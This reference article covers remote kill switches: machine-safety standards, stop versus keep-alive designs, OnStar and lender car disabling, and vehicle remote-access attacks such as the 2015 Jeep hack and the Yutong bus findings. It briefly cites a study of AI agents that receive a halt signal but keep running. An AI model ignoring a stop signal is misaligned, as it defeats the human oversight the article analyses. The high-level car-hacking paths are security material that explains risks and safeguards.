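# Remote kill switches for AI systems and robots

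## What a remote kill switch consists of

A remote kill switch halts a machine or program from a distance, whatever it is doing at the time. The idea comes from industry. Refineries and chemical plants have safety systems that halt a process when instruments detect dangerous conditions, and factory machines have large red stop buttons that anyone nearby can press. Cars have had remote switches for years, and lawmakers now want them for robots and for the AI models that run in data centres. *AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 guide for policymakers by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, defines a kill switch broadly as a way for an organisation to rapidly shut down a process that it believes is contributing to a harmful or unwanted event.

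Stopping a machine is harder from a distance. Someone standing beside it can see whether it still moves and can often pull the plug. Someone in another city depends on equipment and on other people, and may lose control if authorized people cannot stop the machine or if someone without authorization gains the ability to stop it.

Emergency stops, pauses and recalls are easy to confuse with remote kill switches. An emergency stop is a control at or near a machine that halts dangerous motion at once. The European Union's new Machinery Regulation (available on EUR-Lex) requires one on most machines. It must be visible, quick to reach and functional in every operating mode, and releasing it must not restart the machine. The regulation applies from January 2027 (Intertek, *Bringing Safety into the Digital Age*, 2025). A pause halts work so that it can resume from the same point, so the machine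 usually stays powered. A recall corrects a defect in a whole series of products over days or months, so it can't stop a machine that is already out of control.

The categories can overlap in a single device. For example, a crane operator's radio handset may have an emergency stop button. *BS EN 60204-1:2018*, the British edition of the International Electrotechnical Commission's machine-safety standard IEC 60204-1, allows this as long as the machine has another emergency stop.

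### The chain of a remote stop

Every remote stop depends on the same chain of events. Someone notices a problem, someone with authority decides to stop the machine, and someone issues the command. A channel carries the command, a receiver checks it, and an actuator (a relay, a valve, a brake) cuts power or stops motion. The machine then reaches a safe state, and confirmation comes back.

A problem can go unnoticed when nobody is watching, or when the screen shows a malfunctioning machine as normal. For driverless mobile machines, the EU regulation provides for a supervisor, a person who watches one or more of them from a distance and can stop them. The supervisor's screen must show the machine's movement completely and accurately, and must raise an alert when something dangerous is about to happen.

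The decision fails when the person who sees the danger has no authority to act, or when those with authority argue while the machine keeps running. Factories largely avoid this problem by letting anyone press the button. Nobody has settled who would decide to stop an AI model, and Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, treats that question as part of what an emergency stop for AI would entail.

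To issue the command, the operator must find and use the right control. A site may have several identical handsets, so each must clearly identify the machine it controls. The IEC also wants designers to prevent confusion between active and inactive emergency stop buttons, because a worker who presses the button on a switched-off handset loses seconds and may not realise it. The control for an AI model may belong to a company that neither developed nor owns the technology. Feldgoise and colleagues therefore list who owns the control and how to contact them among the questions behind any shutdown order.

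The channel may be a radio link, an infrared beam, a mobile network or the internet. The command will not arrive if the machine is out of range, a battery runs flat or interference drowns out the signal.

The receiver has to tell a genuine command from noise and from commands meant for another machine. It can fail by rejecting a real command or accepting a false one. IEC 62745 (IEC, 2017), a companion standard on wireless controls, describes the usual method, in which each message carries an address code to identify the machine it is for and an error-detection code to reveal damage in transit. Manufacturers have two options, one of which is to show that a damaged message goes undetected less than once in 100 million times on a link where noise corrupts one bit in a thousand. These measures protect against accidents. An address code keeps two cranes on one site from responding to each other's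 handsets, but it is a weak defence against someone deliberately imitating a handset. A draft revision (IEC, 2025) adds provisions on cybersecurity.

A command can also arrive intact and have no effect. For example, a motor may keep turning because the contacts of a relay have welded together or the brake has worn out. The same can happen in software. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2025), a study of signals meant to halt AI agents on the web, distinguishes failures of delivery, where the signal never reaches the agent, from failures of compliance, where the agent reads the signal but continues.

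The last two links receive less attention. A safe state is one in which a stopped machine does no further harm. This link fails if, for example, a crane stops but drops its load. Confirmation fails when the operator receives no signal back and must guess whether the machine has stopped, perhaps by walking towards it while it is still moving. IEC's wireless standard mentions a confirmation signal only in a note, as something that can be useful where the wireless link works in both directions. That signal shows only that the receiver is picking up transmissions, so someone still has to measure whether the machine has stopped.

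### Stop commands and keep-alive signals

A break in the chain leads to either a missed stop, in which the machine should have halted and did not, or a false stop, in which it halted although no authorised person wanted it to. Which error occurs depends largely on which of two basic designs the switch uses.

The first design uses a stop command, a message that tells a running machine to halt. The second uses a keep-alive signal, a repeated message that permits the machine to run, and the machine halts if the signal is lost. IEC's wireless standard calls the results an "active stop" and a "passive stop", respectively. If the link fails, a machine of the first kind keeps running even when someone tries to stop it, while a machine of the second kind halts even if nothing else is wrong. Someone with a radio jammer can therefore keep the first kind running against its operator's wishes or halt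 the second kind at will.

If a radio link loses one message in a hundred at random, three copies of a stop command sent in succession will all be lost once in a million attempts. Repeating the command helps against noise, but not when the link is down.

Suppose the machine needs a keep-alive message ten times a second over the same link. If it halted at the first missing message, it would halt about 360 times an hour. If it halts only after three missing in a row, false stops fall to about one in 28 hours of running, and after five in a row to one in roughly thirty years. Waiting for more missing messages also delays necessary stops. Five missing messages take half a second, during which a vehicle travelling at 10 metres per second covers 5 metres before it begins to brake. Real radio losses also come in bursts, for instance when a truck parks in front of the antenna, so real machines will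 halt more often than calculated here. IEC sets no universal time limit. Manufacturers must derive one from a risk assessment of the particular use, and the operator must get a warning while the signal is fading, before control is lost.

Regulators mostly want both designs together. Under the EU regulation, a remote-controlled mobile machine must stop automatically if it receives a stop signal or if no validation signal arrives within a specified time. It must also stop automatically if the driver loses control or a safety-related part develops a fault. The regulation also requires that a driverless machine with a supervisory function be unable to operate while that function is inactive.

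The machine could also lurch when the signal returns if someone was holding down a lever when contact broke off. To guard against this, IEC's wireless standard first requires a "neutral" message, which maintains the link but starts no dangerous movement. The operator must then act deliberately to restart work.

A keep-alive signal shows that the transmitter works, but it can continue after the operator has fainted, whatever the time limit. Railways faced this problem long ago. On many German trains, the driver must hold down a pedal and release it briefly every 30 seconds, because a heavy bag could also keep the pedal pressed. A remote kill switch can similarly make the signal depend on something a person does.

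### Safe states and the three stop categories

A keep-alive design makes sense only where a halted machine is harmless, or nearly so. A lathe, which spins a piece of metal against a cutting tool, is safe when unpowered. A false stop may ruin the workpiece but injures nobody, so the designer can accept many false stops to avoid one missed stop. Cutting an aircraft's engines in flight, however, creates an emergency, because the aircraft is safe only on the ground and needs minutes of controlled flight to get there. For such a machine, a false stop can be as deadly as a missed one, so the stop command has to start a procedure that the machine still has the power to carry out.

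Many machines lie between the two. A robot arm may be holding a heavy part that falls when the motors lose power. Under the EU regulation, nothing a machine holds may fall or fly off if the power supply or network connection fails. The regulation also exempts machines from having an emergency stop where one would not reduce the risk, either because it would not shorten the stopping time or because it would not allow the special measures the danger requires.

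Engineers describe the options with three stop categories, which IEC defines in IEC 60204-1 by what happens to the power:

| Category | How the machine stops | Power afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the moving parts goes off at once and the machine stops uncontrolled | Off |
| 1 | The machine uses its power to stop under control | Off once it has stopped |
| 2 | The machine uses its power to stop under control | On |

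Category 0 is the simplest, and it works even if the control computer has failed, because nothing has to calculate a braking path. It is not always the quickest, because a heavy spindle without power keeps turning until friction or a brake stops it. Schneider Electric warns users of its drives to stay out of the machine's reach while it coasts. A category 1 stop can use the motor as a brake and may stop the spindle sooner, if the motor and its controller still work. Category 2 suits a machine that must hold a position against gravity, and it is the closest of the three to a pause. Its counterpart in the EU regulation is the "operational stop", which leaves the power on and therefore requires continuous monitoring of the stopped condition.

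An emergency stop must normally be category 0 or 1, depending on a risk assessment. The choice matters because the stop must not create a new hazard, such as upsetting a load, according to the trade magazine Control Design. IEC allows an exception where cutting the power would add danger. The machine may then stay powered after it stops, but it must be monitored, and if it begins to move, the power must be cut without causing a further hazard.

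The loss of a wireless link raises the same issue, because the machine then has to stop with nobody in control. The IEC accepts that the machine may first need to go to a predetermined state, for example by setting down what it is carrying.

### What a remote kill switch has to achieve

Six requirements follow from the chain, and the regulation and standards contain most of them in some form.

- It must be within reach of the right people, at the moment they need it. The EU regulation contains an awkward rule here. A supervisor may stop, start or move a driverless machine only while able to see its movement and working area, directly or on a screen. Read literally, that takes away the remote stop when the camera fails, and the machine's own safety functions have to cover the gap.
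- It must be closed to everyone else. Under the regulation control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attacks, and remote-controlled machines may respond only to signals from the intended control units. IEC suggests a key switch or an access code for portable controls. Each such barrier can also delay a legitimate user, so this requirement is in constant tension with the first.
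- It must be independent of the machine it stops. Lee and colleagues describe the ability to halt a process as a property of its surroundings rather than of the process itself. In hardware this calls for an independent stop circuit, which can halt a machine without the cooperation of the computer that steers it. If the stop command is only one more input to that computer, the fault that makes the stop necessary may also block it.
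- It must be quick, counted from the first sign of trouble to the safe state. A relay that opens in milliseconds is little help if the decision took an hour.
- It must be safe in its effects, on bystanders and on whatever else depends on the machine. The regulation wants stop controls to halt connected equipment too where its continued running would be dangerous. Feldgoise and colleagues raise the opposite concern about AI, where cutting power to a single chip and to a whole data centre are both possible and the broader action disrupts far more. Restarting belongs here as well. According to iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*, a summary of the emergency-stop standard ISO 13850, a person must reset the stop by hand at the place where it began, and the reset may only permit a restart.
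- It must be tested. Functional tests are among the measures that IEC lists against failures in control circuits, and IEC asks for particular care with backup circuits that play no part in normal running. A kill switch may go unused for years, and a fault in it can stay hidden for as long. A test that ends at the receiver leaves out the brake, and also the person on duty who would have to decide.

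## Remote disabling of stolen and unpaid-for cars

Millions of cars already carry a remote kill switch. General Motors (GM) has offered one for stolen cars since the 2009 model year, through its OnStar subscription service. Lenders and used-car dealers fit another kind so that they can immobilise a car when the borrower falls behind on payments.

### Slowing a stolen car

OnStar's advisers reach a car through its telematics unit, a computer that connects the car to its maker's servers over a mobile network. The owner of a stolen car first reports the theft to the police and then gives OnStar the number of the police report. According to OnStar's *Where Do You Think You’re Going, Car Thieves?*, a page for customers in the Middle East, before taking the case further the adviser calls the police to check the number and confirm that they are treating the car as stolen.

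The adviser then locates the car by satellite and gives its position to the police but not to the owner, for safety reasons, according to GM's *About OnStar Stolen Vehicle Assistance*. An owner who knew where the car was might confront the thief.

If the police want the car slowed, officers must first have it in sight. The adviser confirms this with them and rechecks the car's location and description. The adviser can also flash the car's lights so the officers can see that the signal is reaching the right car. The officers must then confirm that conditions are safe before the adviser sends the slowdown signal. The adviser then tells the police the result.

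The signal reduces the engine's power gradually while the steering and brakes keep working, according to PursuitResponse, a website on police pursuit technology. GM's *Stay ahead of vehicle theft this summer with simple steps and OnStar* (2026) says the car slows to idle speed. That is roughly the speed at which an automatic car creeps forward when nobody touches the accelerator. Switching the engine off would be simpler but more dangerous, because in most petrol cars the engine also powers the systems that make steering and braking easier.

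After the arrest, the police can ask OnStar to re-enable the car so that someone can drive it away. According to OnStar's Middle Eastern page, the owner can ask as well.

The slowdown is a stop command, so a car that doesn't receive it keeps running. OnStar warns that hills, tall buildings, tunnels, network congestion, jamming and changes to the car's electronics can all block the service. A well-prepared thief can therefore cause a missed stop, though this leaves the police no worse off than before OnStar existed. A keep-alive signal would prevent such missed stops, but it would suit cars badly because ordinary drivers often lose their mobile connection, and any long tunnel could cause a false stop.

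When GM announced the system, the security technologist Bruce Schneier worried about false stops. In *OnStar to Stop Cars Remotely* (2007), he wrote that letting the police disable a car safely was a good idea but letting criminals do it was a very bad one, and he asked whether the first was possible without the second. GM let subscribers opt out of the slowdown, though its research suggested that 95 percent wanted it. A reader of Schneier's post suggested that the system also compare the GPS positions of the police car and the target, and refuse the command if they were far apart. This would catch an adviser's typing error, which the flashing lights also guard against.

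### Blocking the next start

A year after the first cars with the slowdown feature, OnStar added a milder tool called Remote Ignition Block. Automotive Fleet's *New OnStar Technology Prevents High-Speed Chases* (2009) describes it as a signal that prevents a car from restarting once someone has turned the ignition off. It does not affect a running engine, but a thief who turns the car off to refuel or park overnight cannot start it again.

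Police must confirm the theft before the block is used, but they do not have to see the car. This makes sense because the block takes effect only when the car is standing still with its engine off, which is usually safe. It can also prevent a chase from starting, whereas Stolen Vehicle Slowdown generally ends one that has begun. The block still carries some danger, because if the engine stalls on a railway crossing, the driver cannot restart it.

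GM has since let customers have vehicles disabled without going through the police procedure. Company fleet managers can disable a vehicle directly from GM's fleet software, using a function called Drive Block. In Mexico, owners ask OnStar to immobilise their parked cars as a precaution against theft about 130 times a month, according to Mexico Now's *300,000 Vehicles Now Connected to OnStar in Mexico*.

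### How often police and owners use OnStar

Automotive Fleet reported in 2009 that OnStar received about 600 requests a month for help with stolen vehicles. By July 2026 the average was 1,500 a month in North America, according to GM. Even if all of them came from the United States, a year of requests at that rate would cover less than 3% of the more than 650,000 vehicles stolen there in 2025.

Slowdowns are much rarer, probably because the police need only the car's position in most cases. *OnStar Celebrates Five Years of Stolen Vehicle Slowdowns* (Schmitz, 2013) reports nearly 250 in the first five years, with five to seven a month by the end of that period. That monthly rate is about one slowdown for every hundred requests, based on the 600 monthly requests of 2009. GM's 2026 announcement updates the number of requests but gives no count of slowdowns.

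How quickly a stolen car is recovered depends on how soon everyone agrees that it is stolen. In an early case in 2009, a Californian whose Chevrolet Tahoe had been taken at gunpoint got it back less than 16 minutes after OnStar heard of the carjacking, according to Automotive Fleet. A chase in Wisconsin on the night of 5 July 2026 took longer. *Law enforcement team with On Star to bring high speed pursuit* (Raflik, 2026) reports that officers began following a speeding SUV shortly after 11:30 p.m. and lost it. They found it again but broke off the second pursuit because the driving was so reckless. The driver had also steered towards two officers. During this time, police learned that the SUV was stolen, so they could bring in OnStar. When a state trooper began a third pursuit, OnStar disabled the vehicle, and police had both occupants, reportedly juveniles, in custody at 12:37 a.m.

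The telematics unit could presumably have slowed the SUV during the first pursuit too, but the police did not yet know the car was stolen, and OnStar doesn't slow cars merely for speeding. This rule protects drivers from casual use of the switch, but in Wisconsin it allowed two dangerous chases.

OnStar's overall effect on theft is harder to judge. Mexico Now reports a 76 percent recovery rate for stolen cars with OnStar in Mexico at the end of 2025. That figure includes cars that police found from their location alone, and Mexico Now gives no rate for similar cars without the service.

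### Starter interrupt devices

The devices that lenders use are cheaper and simpler. A starter interrupt device is a relay (an electrically operated switch) with a radio receiver. When a driver turns the key, a small current flows from the ignition switch to the starter, where it closes a heavy contact that lets the battery turn the engine. The installer cuts the thin wire that carries this current and connects the two ends to the relay, usually under the dashboard. The car starts normally while the relay is closed, but the engine won't start once the relay opens.

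A running engine does not need its starter, so a device properly wired into the starter circuit can only prevent the engine from starting. If the relay opens while the car is moving, the driver notices nothing until the next attempt to start. The same relay in the wire to the fuel pump or the ignition coils would shut the engine down in traffic. The steering would become heavy at once, and the brakes would lose their assistance after a few presses of the pedal.

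A missed payment usually triggers the device. Many models first beep for several days as a reminder. If the borrower still does not pay, a lender's employee selects the car on a website, or software does so automatically, and the command goes to the receiver over a wireless network. Once the borrower has paid, the lender sends another command to close the relay. Some earlier devices had a keypad instead. The borrower received a new code with each payment, and the car would not start after the due date without it. The codes acted as a slow keep-alive signal, sent once per payment, so the car would also fail to start if the borrower had paid but had not received the code.

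Lenders argue that the devices let them lend to people with poor credit, whom they would otherwise turn away or charge more. *Miss a Payment? Good Luck Moving That Car*, a 2014 *New York Times* investigation by Michael Corkery and Jessica Silver-Greenberg, reported that about two million cars had the devices and that roughly a quarter of subprime car loans, which go to borrowers with weak credit, involved them. Some borrowers said that lenders had disabled their cars only days after a missed payment. A mother in Las Vegas could not drive her feverish daughter to hospital. Others said that their cars had shut down while idling at traffic lights, and one woman in Nevada said that hers had shut down on a freeway.

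A correctly installed starter interrupt could not have caused that last incident. Either the installer connected the relay to the wrong circuit or something else stopped the engine. The borrower cannot easily find out which, and the lender, who sees only a web page, cannot tell whether the car was moving unless the device reports it.

California has regulated remote disabling devices since 2013, at least for dealers who both sell and finance used cars. The dealer must tell the buyer about the device in writing at the time of sale. Before using it, the dealer must give a first warning five days ahead if the buyer pays weekly, or ten days ahead otherwise, and a final warning at least 48 hours ahead. The buyer must also be able to start a disabled car in an emergency for at least 24 hours after the shutdown. This last rule addresses cases like that of the sick child in Las Vegas, where more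 careful wiring would not have helped.

Warnings do little for borrowers whose cars the lender disables by mistake. In August 2023 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sued USASF Servicing, a company that managed car loans. The bureau alleged that the company had wrongly disabled cars at least 7,500 times, including cars of borrowers who were not in default, and had wrongly sounded payment reminders more than 71,000 times. If the bureau is right, the switch's legitimate owner wrongly disabled cars far more often than any car thief or hacker had.

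### The Austin case of 2010

In late February 2010, customers of Texas Auto Center, a dealer with four lots around Austin, began to complain that their cars would not start or that their horns would not stop honking. Kevin Poulsen reported the case in *Wired* that March in *Hacker Disables More Than 100 Cars Remotely*. The dealer had fitted its cars with Webtech Plus, a system from the Cleveland company Pay Technologies. Staff logged in to a central website, and a pager network relayed their commands to a small box under the dashboard. The box could block the ignition or sound the horn but could not stop a running car.

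The dealer had laid off a 20-year-old employee earlier that month and closed the employee's account. According to the dealer's manager, the former employee got back in with a colleague's login. The intruder first looked up individual customers by name, then found a list of all 1,100 customers with the device. The intruder worked through it in alphabetical order, altering records, disabling cars and setting off horns. More than 100 drivers were affected. Many missed work or called tow trucks, and some disconnected their batteries to silence the horn.

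The dealer at first blamed the complaints on mechanical faults. The trouble lasted five days, until the dealer reset all its employees' passwords. Police then used Pay Technologies' access logs to trace the intruder's internet address to the former employee, whom they arrested.

The technical parts of the system all worked. The website accepted a valid password, the pager network delivered genuine commands, and the boxes carried them out. The failure was in how shutdowns were decided on and ordered. Anyone with one password could disable every car on the list, whether or not the customer owed money. The system evidently did not require a second person to approve a shutdown or stop a single account from disabling one car after another. Closing the former employee's account was the right step, but it achieved little while that person knew a colleague's password.

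Pay Technologies' logs contained evidence of the intrusion from the start, but nobody compared them with the complaints until customers had been stranded for days. An automatic message to the dealer's manager each time a car was disabled would probably have exposed the intruder within an hour.

The harm was limited because the boxes acted only on cars with the engine off. The intruder could strand or annoy people but could not cut the power of a moving car. The designers had given no one that ability, not even the dealer, so the intruder could not gain it with a stolen password.

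### The impaired-driving law and the name "kill switch"

Much of the American argument about kill switches in cars concerns a device to stop drunk and impaired driving that does not yet exist. Section 24220 of the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act, which President Biden signed in November 2021, orders the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, to require such technology in new passenger cars. *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), an NHTSA report to Congress, quotes the Act's definition, under which the technology must passively monitor the driver's performance for signs of impairment, passively detect a blood alcohol level at or above the legal limit, or do both. If it detects either, it must "prevent or limit motor vehicle operation". "Passively" means that the driver does not have to do anything, such as blow into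 a tube.

Those last words explain the nickname, since a car that won't start, or slows down, against its driver's wishes resembles one with a kill switch. The statute describes a sensor and a response inside the car, and it does not require a radio link, a distant operator or any role for the police. It gives the government no power to disable vehicles remotely, although some opponents claim it does, including in the Ron Paul Institute's *US House of Representatives Refuses to Kill the Automobile ‘Kill Switch’ Mandate* (2026). Hughes's *Car 'Kill Switches' Aren't Coming In 2027* (2026) and Consumer Reports' *No, Your Car Isn’t Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027* both reject the version of the story that spread on social media in 2026.

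The opponents have a better argument about what the law leaves open. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union warned shortly after the signing that Congress had given the regulator wide latitude over the design, and that a system that watches every driver could be a disaster for privacy. The statute does not forbid manufacturers from connecting such a system to the telematics unit, which could then send its data out of the car unless NHTSA or another law prevents it.

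NHTSA was supposed to issue the rule by 15 November 2024. It published an early notice asking for information in January 2024 and received more than 3,000 separate comments, but it has not yet proposed a rule. The law allows an extension of up to three years. Once a rule exists, manufacturers have another two to three years to comply, so no rule could bind new cars in 2027. The agency gave no date in its February 2026 report. *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (Fix, 2026), a critical column from 24 October, reported that the regulator had still not issued a rule.

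The main obstacle is accuracy. NHTSA knows of no production car that can passively measure whether a driver is over the legal alcohol limit. Driver-facing cameras are becoming common, but most look for drowsiness, inattention or sudden illness, and NHTSA had already said in its 2024 notice that such states are hard to tell apart. The agency also needs a test that gives manufacturers a definite pass or fail, and it is still developing an artificial "breath" that imitates a drunk driver's.

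Even a very accurate detector would make many mistakes, because Americans make about 227 billion car trips a year. NHTSA estimates that a system with 99.9 percent accuracy could produce millions to tens of millions of errors annually. The number would be higher if the system checked each driver once per trip and was wrong once in a thousand times, because it would then wrongly flag about 227 million trips by sober drivers a year. NHTSA doesn't explain its lower range, which may rest on other assumptions about how often a system would intervene. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimate that there were 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020. The same system would catch all but about 127,000 of those, but almost two in three of the drivers it flagged would be sober.

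These errors have to be weighed against the deaths the law is meant to prevent. In 2023, 12,429 people died in US crashes in which at least one driver had 0.08 grams or more of alcohol per decilitre of blood, about 30 percent of all road deaths. A false stop in a driveway delays the driver and may do much more harm in an emergency, but failing to stop a drunk driver can result in a death.

NHTSA considers preventing a parked car from moving probably effective. It is much less sure what a car should do if it detects impairment while the driver is already on the road, and warns that stopping in a traffic lane could have serious unintended consequences. OnStar leaves that judgement to police officers who can see the traffic, whereas an automatic system would have to act without them while an apparently impaired driver was at the wheel.

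Congress has repeatedly argued over the mandate without settling it. On 22 January 2026 the House voted 268 to 164 to reject an amendment by Representative Thomas Massie that would have cut off funds for section 24220, according to the House Democratic Whip's *H.R. 7148* (2026). In the spring Representatives Chip Roy and Eric Burlison each offered amendments to repeal the section. In June the House Appropriations Committee voted 34 to 27 to approve a transport funding bill with a provision to block money for developing the rule, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill Blocking Drunk Driving ‘Kill Switch’* (2026). Representative Scott Perry has been promoting a separate repeal bill, the No Kill Switches in Cars Act, on grounds of privacy and cost, according to McGreevy's *Joe Biden mandated all new vehicles come installed with a 'kill switch.'* (2026). The mandate was still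 in force when Fix wrote in October.

### Who has to agree and who steers

OnStar's slowdown requires at least three parties to agree. The owner reports the theft, the police confirm it and judge whether the road is safe, and the adviser sends the signal. Any of them can prevent a wrongful stop by refusing. Texas Auto Center's system needed only one person with a password, and a fleet manager who uses Drive Block can also act without the police.

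However, OnStar's requirement that the owner and the police agree is a procedure that people can skip. OnStar says its advisers get police confirmation by talking to officers, and the car itself presumably cannot tell whether that conversation took place. Someone who gained an adviser's access, or broke into the servers behind it, might be able to disable a car without the owner or the police. The problem extends beyond theft recovery because manufacturers have wider remote access to the cars they have sold.

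These designs also rely on the driver to stop the car somewhere safe. OnStar slows a stolen car gradually and leaves the controls working so that the thief can pull over. The signal can't guide the car through traffic or keep it from stopping on a railway crossing, so the system depends on the thief wanting to avoid a crash. A starter interrupt avoids this problem because it takes effect only after the driver has parked. In a car without a driver, the car's own computer must find a safe place to stop.

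## Remote access that manufacturers keep to vehicles they have sold

A manufacturer may be able to stop a vehicle remotely even if the vehicle has no built-in kill switch. Modern vehicles download software and report faults over a mobile network, and that connection can reach the parts that make the vehicle move. GM built OnStar's slowdown command to stop cars and added police checks on its use. Remote access built for maintenance may lack such checks, and a buyer may never learn that it could also stop the vehicle.

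### From the mobile network to the engine

The connection starts at the telematics unit, which in some vehicles is part of the touchscreen system. The unit connects to an internal network of small computers, each controlling one part of the vehicle, such as the engine, the brakes or an electric vehicle's battery. In most vehicles this network is a controller area network (CAN) bus. A standard CAN message includes a label for its content but no proof of its sender, so the brake computer cannot easily distinguish a genuine message from one sent by a compromised radio.

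To limit the damage, many manufacturers place a gateway between the computers that communicate with the outside world and those that control motion. The gateway passes on only certain messages. For example, it may let the radio read the vehicle's speed, so that the music gets louder on a motorway, but block anything the radio sends towards the brakes. It can't block everything if the manufacturer wants to update the engine's or battery's software remotely.

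Anyone who gains remote access to a vehicle can stop it with a command its computers already accept, such as a workshop test that shuts off a fuel injector. They can also send an over-the-air update that keeps the engine or battery from switching on. A manufacturer can do this by mistake. In October 2025, an update left some Jeep Wrangler 4xe hybrids without power, in some cases while they were moving, according to the technology site Ars Technica. Jeep then sent out a fix.

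### The Jeep Cherokee takeover of 2015

In 2010 researchers at two American universities showed that messages on a car's internal network could kill the engine and affect the brakes. Critics replied that anyone close enough to plug into a car could cut a cable instead. The following year the researchers repeated the attack from a distance, using the telematics unit as one of three ways in, but they did not name the car. In *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle*, Valasek and Miller (2015) showed that they could reach a 2014 Jeep Cherokee from anywhere in the United States.

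The Jeep's radio unnecessarily accepted incoming connections from the mobile network. It was also connected to both of the car's internal networks, including the one for the engine, brakes and steering. A separate chip handled the radio's messages to those networks, so breaking into the radio was not enough by itself. But that chip accepted altered software, and no gateway beyond it protected the brakes or the steering.

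In a demonstration that *Wired* published on 21 July 2015, researchers cut the transmission of a Jeep while a *Wired* reporter was driving it on a highway, leaving the car without power to move. They later disabled the brakes, and the car ended up in a ditch, according to Scientific American's *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible*.

Two protections inside the car limited the attack after the outer defences had failed. The most powerful commands were diagnostic ones meant for mechanics, and most of the car's computers ignored them above 5 to 10 miles per hour, so the researchers could disable the brakes or take full control of the steering only below those speeds. The brake computer also detected when false messages from the collision-prevention system contradicted genuine ones, and it switched that feature off instead of braking.

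Valasek and Miller had told Fiat Chrysler about the first weakness in October 2014, and the company released a patch on 16 July 2015. A week later it told the road-safety regulator, NHTSA, that it was recalling about 1.4 million vehicles, more than the hundreds of thousands the researchers thought were at risk. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2015), the opening document of its inquiry into the recall, lists no complaints, crashes or injuries, and the only incident on file is the researchers' own demonstration. Fiat Chrysler said that no unauthorised remote hack of its vehicles had happened in the real world, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Fiat Chrysler recalls 1.4 million Dodge, Jeep, Ram vehicles over hacking concerns*.

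The mobile carrier removed the long-range danger almost at once by blocking the connection inside its own network, on 22 July according to Fiat Chrysler or 24 July according to Valasek and Miller. After that, an attacker had to be close to the car. Repairing the vehicles took much longer because the company mailed owners the new software on USB drives. FCA US's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) shows about three-quarters repaired by spring 2016 and 98.6 percent by July 2017, leaving about 19,000 unrepaired.

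### The OnStar app

Also in July 2015, the security researcher Samy Kamkar showed that an attacker could send commands to GM cars through their owners' phones. OnStar's RemoteLink app let subscribers find their car, unlock it, start the engine, sound the horn or flash the lights. Kamkar built a small device that intercepted the app's traffic when the owner's phone was nearby. The app did not properly check that it was connected to OnStar's server, so it sent the owner's login details to the device. Kamkar could then send the car any command that the owner could.

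Those commands did not include slowing or stopping a moving car. Kamkar could start the engine but not drive away, because the car needed its key to go into gear. The attack did not reach the car's internal network directly or give access to the adviser's controls for Stolen Vehicle Slowdown. GM fixed the app within days. As with the stolen password in Austin, the intruder could do only what the legitimate user could do. A company that adds a "disable my car" button to its app should therefore assume that a thief may be able to use it.

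### What Ruter found in a Yutong bus

Both 2015 attacks came from outsiders. Ruter, the public transport operator for Oslo and the surrounding county of Akershus, examined what a manufacturer could do with its own access. In 2025 it tested two electric buses in an isolated environment inside a mountain. One was a new bus from the Chinese company Yutong, and the other was a three-year-old bus from the Dutch manufacturer VDL. Yutong says it holds more than 10 percent of the global market (Kok, 2026, *China’s bus giant Yutong wants to win the world over*).

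The Yutong bus could receive updates over the air, but the VDL bus could not. The Yutong bus's mobile connection, which used a Romanian SIM card, gave access to the control system for the battery and power supply. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* concludes that Yutong could "in theory" stop the bus or make it unusable. Ruter also looked into fears of spying and found that the cameras in the buses had no internet connection.

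Ruter found a path to the buses' power supply, but it did not report that anyone had used it to shut down a bus. According to ScandAsia, Ruter also found no evidence that Yutong had misused its access. Some press reports went further, including Fortune (2025), which wrote that the test had shown that the manufacturer could turn the buses off remotely.

Yutong called remote control of its buses technically impossible. According to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, the company said that it updates buses only with the operator's explicit approval, and that the updates affect comfort, displays and diagnostics but not the systems that control the vehicle. This is hard to reconcile with Ruter's finding about the battery and power supply. The discrepancy may arise because Yutong described what its updates do, while Ruter described what the connection could reach. Settling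 the matter would require an independent party to try to send a stop command through the update channel of a real bus and publish the result.

Ruter's experts also found weaknesses in a Chinese update platform that Yutong and other companies use. The provider has since fixed them. A manufacturer's promise not to misuse its access doesn't protect against an outsider who gets into the same channel through a supplier.

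### How other buyers responded

Norway had about 850 Yutong electric buses in service, according to newmobility.news' *Worries about Chinese Yutong buses’ remotely operated ‘kill switch’* (2025). Movia, the transport authority for the Copenhagen region, had 469 Chinese-made buses and began reviewing the risk that someone could deactivate them remotely.

Movia published the resulting assessment by the consultancy EY in September 2026. EY found no documented reason to treat Chinese buses as a greater cybersecurity risk than others, according to EconoTimes' *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security* (2026). Yutong's documents met every criterion for software updates. But EY relied on questionnaires and documents and did not test a bus, so its assessment cannot refute what Ruter found by examining one. Movia now wants clearer contract terms on remote access, updates and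 incident reporting.

Singapore has ordered 100 Yutong buses, due to enter service in stages from the end of 2026. In January its transport ministry said manufacturers had assured it that the electric buses already in use could not receive remote commands. The ministry added that independent technical assessments were under way.

Experts disagree about how likely a deliberate shutdown is. A 2026 commentary from the Singapore research school RSIS warned that a foreign power could sabotage a country's transport to weaken it before an attack. In an August 2026 consultation paper, *Forslag til endring i forskrift om utslippskrav til kjøretøy ved offentlig anskaffelse*, Norway's transport ministry (Samferdselsdepartementet) considers it unlikely that Chinese actors would attack their own vehicle brands. The ministry does not rule out attacks on Norwegian buses by others, and it notes that the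 weakness can affect any modern bus, electric or diesel, wherever it was made.

The ministry worries more about how many buses could stop at once. The Norwegian road authority expects that by 2033, without new measures, about 60 percent of the country's buses will come from countries with which Norway has no security cooperation. Norway would need buses to evacuate civilians and move soldiers in a crisis, and an attack on one dominant supplier could take much of the fleet out of service. The supplier could also disable the fleet more slowly, without sending any signal to the buses, by withholding parts or service.

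### A simulated manufacturer in Australia

In September 2026 the Australian television programme *Four Corners* broadcast a demonstration on a BYD Shark 6, a Chinese pickup truck. The programme makers had asked the security company Fortify Labs to simulate a manufacturer's access and show how someone could abuse it. According to Fortify Labs' *BYD Shark 6* (2026), the testers needed physical access to install their software on the touchscreen computer, but could then control that software remotely. They had to connect a small computer to the truck's internal wiring to switch off the headlights and start the wipers.

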